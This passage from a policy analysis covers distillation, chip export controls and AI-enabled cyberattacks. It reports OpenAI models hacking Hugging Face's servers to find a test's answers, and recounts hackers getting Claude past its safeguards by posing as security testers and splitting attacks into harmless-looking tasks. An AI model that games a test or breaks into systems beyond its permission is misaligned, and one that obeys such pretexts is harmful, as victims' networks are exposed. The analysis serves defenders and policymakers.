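That threat should worry a military laboratory much less than Alibaba, which sells worldwide and has shares listed in New York. Carrying it out could also hurt American companies. China's Commerce Ministry noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and it promised to take "all measures necessary" in response to sanctions. If sanctions come after a model's release, the published weights remain available. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the administration's plans in the spring would frighten Chinese laboratories.

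A criminal with a stolen login is even less exposed to sanctions, since the Treasury cannot list a person it has not identified. It could list a reseller, which would make it harder for them to collect payments.

Congress could remove some of the legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was not law as of mid-November. If the Act passed and BIS added particular models to the control list, developers would need a licence to serve Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. But they could not tell when they needed one for a reseller's anonymous customers.

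A law specifically against distillation could define the offence by conduct, such as collecting answers in bulk through false accounts to train a competing model. This would spare researchers and companies that distil with permission. It would also settle whether distillation counts as theft, which would give sanctions a clearer legal basis. The offence would still be hard to prove, because the developer can see who asked the questions but not what they did with the answers.

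Congress might achieve more by helping developers share information. A network that spreads its requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini may look harmless to each company alone. The September advisory asks developers, cloud companies and resellers to pool what they know, but SecureWorld points out that it does not say who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have. Competitors that exchange customer data have reason to worry about antitrust and privacy law. A statute could give them legal protection, and the shared warnings would help against stolen keys as well as distillers.

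### Duties to check customers

Legislators could also require developers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the types that fraudsters abused most often. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and making their products easy to access. A company that asks for a passport will lose customers to competitors that ask only for an email address, so a legal duty would help by applying to all of them.

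The duty would have to cover resellers too. The Atlantic Council proposes that every reseller and business customer disclose its ultimate owner. This would reveal who owns an ordinary subsidiary in Singapore, and it would make a network of 20,000 false accounts much more expensive to run, since each would need a convincing identity. A state-backed company could still pay a firm with respectable local owners to buy access for it. But distillation takes millions of answers, and a front company that suddenly sends that many prompts on a few narrow subjects is likely to attract attention. An intelligence service that wants help with only one operation can send far fewer prompts, so it is less likely to be noticed.

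The advisory recommends that developers also give suspected distillers worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning, and do so without telling them, because a distiller that knew would switch accounts. The Next Web objects that every false alarm leaves an ordinary customer with a worse product and no way to find out. A law that encouraged this practice should at least require developers to record their suspicions and let an outside auditor review the records.

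Identity checks do almost nothing to stop the use of stolen logins, because the thief uses the account of a customer who passed them. Spending limits, keys that expire quickly and automatic blocks on sudden surges in use are more useful. Cloud companies have little incentive to impose these while the victim pays the bill. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud. A similar rule for AI services, perhaps with an exception for customers who publish their own keys by mistake, would make the provider pay for much of a million-dollar theft. It would hurt resellers like Jet Night, which need large volumes, but an APT group that used a stolen account for a few dozen requests a day would probably still go unnoticed.

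## Training a model independently and the control of chips

A government with no other way to get a capable model could still have one trained domestically. Few criminals or hacking groups could afford this, but they benefit when others do it and publish the weights. Chinese companies released several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so slowing their training would also delay the release of models that criminals elsewhere can download. The United States has tried to slow AI training in China since 2022, mainly by restricting exports of AI chips.

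### Why chips are easier to control than weights

AI chips are physical goods, and each stage of their production has few suppliers. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's market for AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's best chips, and the most advanced chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States therefore needs only a few other countries to cooperate to control them.

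A frontier training run also takes too many chips to hide easily. A three-month run of 10²⁶ operations needs 32,000 H100s, which would fill 4,000 ordinary AI servers and draw about 45 megawatts, including cooling.

But a chip that gets past the controls stays useful for years. IFP, a Washington think tank, says developers have kept using older generations of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips from the H100's generation. Better enforcement in 2026 therefore does little about chips smuggled in 2024.

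### From buying chips to renting them

BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. The rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and kept selling otherwise similar chips. A year later BIS replaced the speed criterion with performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because buyers were moving chips to China through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

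In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to its export controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic semiconductor industry.

The Trump administration then loosened the policy, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

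Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that bought the chips itself and rented them to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began selling computing power to China.

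### The rule of November 2026

BIS restricted this business with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule's stated purpose is to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

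Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was less strict. It let one recipient import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department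 Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work as if they were a single data centre. It also counts access through an intermediary. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of the data centres needing a licence. The company could run separate copies of a model in all ten, but if it connected them to train one model, they would probably count as linked.

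The data centres must also find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. If a centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation. A centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought its chips lawfully years ago. Centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm also confirms that the rule removed 4E091, the unenforced entry for closed weights.

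BIS made an exception for computing power used only to recommend products or content, as shops and social networks do, if someone files the details with it. BIS will also judge licence applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean BIS is open to granting them, but notes that BIS has not said which factors it will consider.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of quantity or intended use. BIS says these five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the supplier reports each one to BIS. According to National Law Review (2026), the monthly reports must name the parties, the final destination and the number of chips. They should at least give investigators a better record than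 they have had so far.

### What 750 chips can do

If each of the 750 chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed, in 90 days they perform

750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 1/43 of 10²⁶. The table shows how long the same chips would need for several tasks, using the earlier sections' estimates of training computation.

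| Task | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune Mistral's Large 4 on 305 million tokens | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 5 minutes |
| Train a model like Large 4 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| Match the largest known Chinese training runs | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

A company that stays below the threshold could train a respectable model, but by the time it matched the largest Chinese training runs, its competitors would be two years ahead.

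Running a finished model is much easier than training one. A trillion-weight model needs about 16 H200s, so 750 H200s could run 46 copies at once, each serving many users. A state hacking group that had stolen or downloaded such a model could use all 46 copies against different targets without anyone needing a licence under the data-centre threshold.

A criminal gang would rarely come near the threshold. The rule also covers only computing power for companies with headquarters or parent companies in the listed places, so it doesn't apply to a gang that rents a few dozen chips through a firm in Cyprus. The rule limits training much more than use, as its drafters intended. It can keep a model from criminals only by delaying the company that would have published it.

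### BIS's authority and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS's legal position is strongest when the chips are still in the United States, because it has long required licences for goods that a buyer intends to put to a forbidden use. Its position is weaker when a Malaysian data centre already owns its chips and takes on a Chinese customer. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, although no chip moves. This interpretation also departs from the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

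BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already barred these rentals when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. A court may find it hard to accept that the industry misread the rule for three years while BIS enforced it against nobody and asked Congress for a new law.

The Remote Access Security Act would put remote access under the same licensing and penalties as exports (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed the bill 369 to 22, and two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a Senate version, but the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

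Congress may settle part of the question in another bill. Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. If it passes, BIS will have a much firmer basis for the November rule. Because these provisions cover chips, they would probably leave open whether access to a hosted model is an export.

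The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported chips or monitor the buyer's inventory. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But a few days before the agreement, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to install software that can report where its chips are. Tracking would make a missing shipment easier to notice, but it could not reveal that an unauthorized customer was using a chip kept at its approved location.

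### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because researchers must extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would account for about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training that year.

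Epoch AI's later *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate. It concludes, with 90 per cent confidence, that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with the same peak speed as between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The lower end is better supported, since indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

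Customs data offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Not every server contains AI chips. Customs agencies also often disagree about where goods came from, but a $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain by differences in record-keeping.

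Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling since President Trump returned to office. One man arrested in California is accused of sending more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and faces up to 20 years in prison. These cases show that the government can catch individual smugglers, but if Epoch's median estimate is right, most of the trade has escaped prosecution.

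The US government can act slowly even on a good lead, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was one of Nvidia's major customers. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person that June, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

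The *New York Times* nevertheless reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia replied that Commerce had given it permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. Singapore's police gave Megaspeed's former chief executive a warning over suspected false declarations because they found too little evidence to charge her, according to NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'*.

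The US Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List until November 23, 2026. By then Megaspeed was at the centre of a political scandal, because US officials suspected its former chief executive, who was close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies this.

If the $2 billion claim is true, a single company diverted a significant amount of computing power. At $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, $2 billion buys 50,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. CoCom took years to learn that four milling machines had been sent to Leningrad. The Americans suspected Megaspeed much sooner, but suspicion alone did not stop the shipments.

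Licensed sales could also have supplied China with more chips than smuggling did. By May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, more than Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. Better enforcement therefore can't do much to limit China's computing power until a government decides how many chips it will allow to be sold openly.

### China's computing power

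ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents two estimates of China's computing power, made separately by two writers who compared results only at the end. One added up chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and Western cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The second writer admitted to a good deal of guesswork and warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

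Nearly three million H100s provide a lot of computing power, but far less than American companies are buying. Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a country whose supply grows more slowly falls further behind.

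This shortage does not prevent a large training run. The 32,000 H100s needed for 10²⁶ operations are just over one per cent of the estimated Chinese total. Yet the largest known Chinese runs used only about a fifth of that computation, because the country's chips are spread among many companies, which also need them to serve customers and test new methods. The controls probably slow Chinese laboratories more by limiting how many experiments they can run than by making any one model impossible to train.

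The laboratories' statements support this. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. A founder might exaggerate the shortage to win state support or make his results look more impressive. But the complaint also undercuts Beijing's message that the controls have failed, so it probably contains a good deal of truth.

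China's own chips have filled only part of the gap. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Epoch AI judged that these were not enough for training at the frontier, because many developers had to share them and they often had defects. High-bandwidth memory is probably another bottleneck, since each AI chip needs it and the United States has restricted it. Huawei may solve these problems, but Nvidia's chips will also have improved by then.

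### How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Chip controls limit how much computation a developer can perform, but developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability because they find better ways to arrange a model's layers, select training data and use each chip. Recent estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to sixfold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving every eight months, which is at the low end, at 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the reduction was about fourfold a year.

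If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of *k* is

*t* = log *k* ÷ log *r*.

A developer with 750 H100s can perform one forty-third of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the developer could reach it in a 90-day run after log 43 ÷ log 3 = 3.4 years at the slower rate, or after 2.1 years at the faster one. The next table gives the number of H100s needed to reach that ability in 90 days.

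| Years from now | Threefold reduction a year | Sixfold reduction a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 |

The threshold is probably stronger than these figures suggest. Some improvements seem to help mainly in very large training runs, so a developer with 750 chips may gain less from them. Finding new methods also takes computing power, though a laboratory can copy published methods and use distillation to skip some of the work. Even so, a fixed threshold cannot keep a given ability out of reach for long.

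Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up. At the sixfold rate, BIS would have to cut its limit from 750 chips to 125 after one year and about 21 after two. A limit that low would apply to thousands of ordinary businesses. A fixed threshold is more useful for preserving the leading laboratories' lead than for stopping others from training today's best model. Those laboratories also benefit from better methods and have far more chips, so a company held to 750 chips would still be behind the frontier in three years, even if it could by then train today's best model.

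### Whether the controls slowed China

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Smuggling weakens them, and, as Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue, a shortage of chips forces laboratories to be efficient. DeepSeek, for example, used less memory and trained on synthetic data (text written by AI models). Chinese chipmakers also gain guaranteed customers when their best foreign competitor is barred from selling to those customers. On this view, the controls sped up the development of substitutes that will eventually make the controls useless.

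Defenders of the controls can reply that Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and that every laboratory wants to use its chips efficiently. DeepSeek's methods would have been at least as useful if the company had had ten times as many chips. The United States and its allies also restricted chipmaking machines along with the chips, so China's chipmakers have to work without some of the best foreign equipment.

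Both accounts are probably partly right, since they describe different periods. In the 2020s, the controls have left Chinese laboratories with less computing power than they wanted. They may also lead China to make enough of its own chips sooner. The evidence for the shortage is better because it rests on chip counts and complaints from people who wanted more. Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers knows how many good chips those companies would have made by now if Nvidia had been free to sell to their customers.

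Researchers could narrow the dispute if they knew how many working AI chips Chinese factories make each year, how much memory those chips have, and which models Chinese laboratories trained on them. It would also help to know which chips Chinese companies buy when they have a choice. Sales under the H200 licences might have shown this, but no chips had shipped by May, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the buyers, Beijing or the licence terms were responsible.

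The February 2027 deadline for existing data centres may provide a better test. Some Chinese laboratories rely heavily on chips rented abroad, while others mostly use their own. If only the first group's models fall behind after the deadline, a lack of computing power was holding that group back. If both groups keep pace, better methods, domestic chips or smuggling have made up for the loss. The comparison will be of little use if BIS grants most of the licences.

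## What attackers do with available models and what a delay is worth

Chip controls affect future models, but attackers already use the ones available today. Most of the well-documented cases come from AI companies, which can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An attacker who runs downloaded weights on their own machines leaves no such record, so the public evidence is fairly good for hosted models but poor for open-weight models that attackers run themselves.

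### State-linked groups

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

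The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a server or checking a password. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. But Claude reported some passwords that did not work and some secrets that turned out to be public, so the hackers had to check its claims.

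No law in force at the time would have stopped the hackers. They had only hosted access, so controls on weights and chips did not affect them. American regulations forbid knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence, but Anthropic did not know whom it was serving. Even an order like the one of June 2026 would have worked only if Anthropic had responded as it did then, by switching the model off for everyone. Anthropic ended the campaign through its own monitoring, but only after some intrusions had succeeded.

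Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more automated operation by Russian-speaking hackers, whom it links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Their software used Claude to check whether security products had begun to detect their malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until it was no longer detected. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but a company cannot apply them to a customer who hides their identity.

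Another group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, had Claude search around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. At least two of its members were undergraduates. One of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. This rule was already stricter than the law, but the group got around it.

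Google also found state-backed hackers from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to look for flaws, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. A group that loses access to one model may therefore lose only some of its tools.

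### Criminals and a lone activist

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates using Claude in 2026. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there by mistake. Another broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. When the affiliates found a victim's keys for Claude, they used those keys to run their own attacks, in one case for about three weeks.

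One French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. The activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, got into at least 14 and published a searchable database of people associated with a political movement.

Nearly everything these people did was already illegal, and identity checks do not stop people who use stolen keys. No law required spending limits, which might have ended the ShinyHunters affiliates' free use sooner, though perhaps not the activist's.

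In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described another criminal case, and called it the first time the company had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source tool for managing servers, and the criminals planned to use it on many victims. Mistakes in how they had set it up probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

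Google Threat Intelligence Group does not believe that the criminals used its Gemini model. Without knowing which model they used, nobody can say whether a control would have stopped them. If they downloaded it, no existing control would have stopped them. But Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker fixed it. The update blocked the exploit for everyone who installed it, whichever model the criminals had used.

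At least one group failed to get the model it wanted. Russian-speaking criminals who had previously robbed hotel-booking sites attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. They stole one company's keys to several commercial models, but they wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen ways of reaching it, without success. Restricting access therefore stopped determined criminals, though a state would be much harder to stop.

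Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos in any of its cyber cases up to August 2026, and credits its safeguards. For Mythos, the short list of permitted users is at least as good an explanation. Attackers ran all of these campaigns with other models, so a control that applies only to the newest model would not have stopped them.

### How defenders can use a lead

The argument for delay is strongest when a new model is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. If the developer gives it first to the people who maintain important software, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a model as good. The benefit lasts after the delay ends, because an attacker with the same model can't exploit a repaired flaw.

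How much time defenders have to spare depends on the capability lag *L* and on how quickly they work:

*S* = *L* − (*a* + *f* + *p* + *u*),

where *a* is the wait for access, *f* the time to find a flaw, *p* the time to write a patch and *u* the time users take to install it. If *S* is negative, attackers have an equal model before the users are safe.

A reasonable estimate of the lag in 2026 is four to seven months. CAISI's overall ratings imply about half a year, and its finding on hacking fits the lower end. *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (Afonin, 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older.

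The repair speeds come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its work with defenders. It says a serious flaw found by the company's Mythos Preview model takes two weeks to patch on average. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The table assumes a month to find a flaw and 45 days for users to install the patch, and compares a two-week repair with one that takes the full 90 days.

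| Wait for access | Time to write the patch | Total time needed | Time to spare with a 4-month lag | Time to spare with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 89 days | 31 days | 121 days |
| None | 90 days | 165 days | −45 days | 45 days |
| 60 days | 14 days | 149 days | −29 days | 61 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 225 days | −105 days | −15 days |

Defenders who get the model immediately and repair quickly finish in time whether attackers lag by four months or seven. If defenders repair slowly, four months is too short. If they also wait two months for access, even seven months is too short, and the restriction doesn't help them with that flaw.

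These figures optimistically assume that somebody starts work on each flaw as soon as the model finds it. A volunteer who receives 50 reports in a week will take much longer than two weeks to deal with the last one.

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws among the methods opportunistic hackers use. They don't need the restricted model to do this, so a user who waits a year to update may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

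### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried this approach with Project Glasswing, which it announced on April 7, 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of selling it (Anthropic, 2026). The first group of about 50 organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

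Within weeks, Anthropic and the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This increase suggests that each stronger model will find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders would need a new head start on attackers with each generation of models.

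Anthropic itself also used Claude to search open-source software for flaws, and repairs have lagged far behind its reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's May 22 count of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known patches. By November 2, the page listed 5,087 reports in 680 projects and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws about seven months after the April announcement. If an equally capable open-weight model had been released that day, attackers could have used it to find up to 4,458 flaws that were still unpatched.

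The true number is lower, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some may be false alarms. But outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, so most are probably real, even if that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will choose not to fix.

The gap was also growing, as the number of reports rose by about 21 a day between the two dates and the number of patches by about three. At three patches a day, clearing the remaining reports would take nearly four years. Companies that repair their own code can patch much faster. Anthropic says that business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day.

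The same lead was therefore worth a good deal to companies with paid security teams and much less to projects that depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also had a backlog. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. The rest would be valuable to a thief even after duplicates were removed.

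Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its model is powerful and that restricting it was wise. VulnCheck, a security company, complained in June that the public record listed just 27 fixed flaws and had not grown in almost three weeks, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories. By November the page listed dozens of public records that outsiders can check, including some for flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and FreeBSD. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered three of its November totals after finding duplicates.

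On this evidence, open-source software would benefit more from extra people to check reports and write patches than from a longer delay. Governments could fund that work without restricting anyone.

### What restrictions cost defenders

A model that only 200 organisations can use is unavailable to nearly every defender. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Some excluded defenders benefit indirectly, since a hospital is safer when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows. But none of the 200 organisations will look for flaws in software the hospital commissioned, and its own staff cannot use Mythos to look for them.

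The June order took Fable away from defenders for 18 days and Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and security researchers wrote a letter against the shutdown. In the table's most favourable case with a four-month lag, defenders have 31 days to spare, and an 18-day interruption would use up more than half of that. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with either model through August, so there is no public evidence that the shutdown stopped an attack. Anthropic opposed the order and might have missed something, but the harm to defenders is clearer than the benefit.

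Safeguards can also block defenders' work when they most need help. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an AI system had broken into its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading hosted models, but their filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that the company didn't have to send the stolen passwords and keys in the log to an outside provider.

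Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its own models, rather than a state or criminal attacker, had carried out the attack while looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking ability. It said it had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test. Afonin points out that the defenders were the only party in the incident subject to a usage policy.

No law required the filters that blocked Hugging Face. But after the June order, a developer could reasonably fear losing a product over one widely publicised jailbreak, and the easiest way to reduce that risk is to refuse more requests. The developer can make exceptions for people it has vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lifts some safeguards for approved security professionals. A company that has just found an intruder has little time to apply, so it would need approval in advance.

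Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It is a better argument against a blanket ban on capable open weights, because such a ban could have left the company with a weaker model or none. However, CAISI criticised GLM-5.2 for helping to develop attack software. The model's tendency to comply with requests made it useful to Hugging Face and would make it just as useful to a criminal.

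### The balance for states

A restriction may not delay a capable state for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it, a leading intelligence service may be able to steal a restricted model within weeks of its completion, and the lag in the table would shrink to almost nothing. Defenders should still get the model early, because their patches also protect against attackers who steal it, but they could not count on finishing those patches before the attackers use the model.

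Patches also address only part of what state hackers do. The Russian group got in mainly by tricking people into approving a sign-in to their email accounts, which exploits no flaw that a software update could fix. A state can also wait years for a ministry to fall behind on its updates. A delay helps most if the most likely targets, such as defence companies and government networks, get both early access and help with repairs.

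The June order did nearly the opposite. A Ukrainian ministry could not have used Fable to check its own systems, while Anthropic still sold older models from the same families that Russian hackers had used against Ukraine. The worldwide cut-off therefore did little to hinder state attackers, and much of the harm fell on the people they attack.

### The balance for criminals

Criminals are less able than states to steal a guarded model, as the failed attempts to reach Anthropic's unreleased model suggest. Most will have to wait until somebody publishes an equally capable model or sells one without effective safeguards, so a restricted release probably delays them by about that long. Defenders can repair systems in that time, which leaves criminals fewer possible victims, even if many remain.

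The value of a delay is still limited by what criminals can already do. The ShinyHunters affiliates started most of their intrusions with stolen passwords and keys, and completed some within hours using ordinary Claude models. Keeping Mythos from them would not have protected those victims. It might have prevented a large increase in attacks through newly discovered flaws, though that benefit is hard to measure.

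Small organisations suffer much of the harm because they attract extortion gangs and are unlikely to be on a list of approved users. Most of them could not repair commercial software even if they had Mythos, so giving early access to their suppliers is more useful than giving it to each of them. Early access for suppliers works best where they can install updates automatically. If customers have to install the updates themselves, many will still be running the old version when criminals get an equally capable model.
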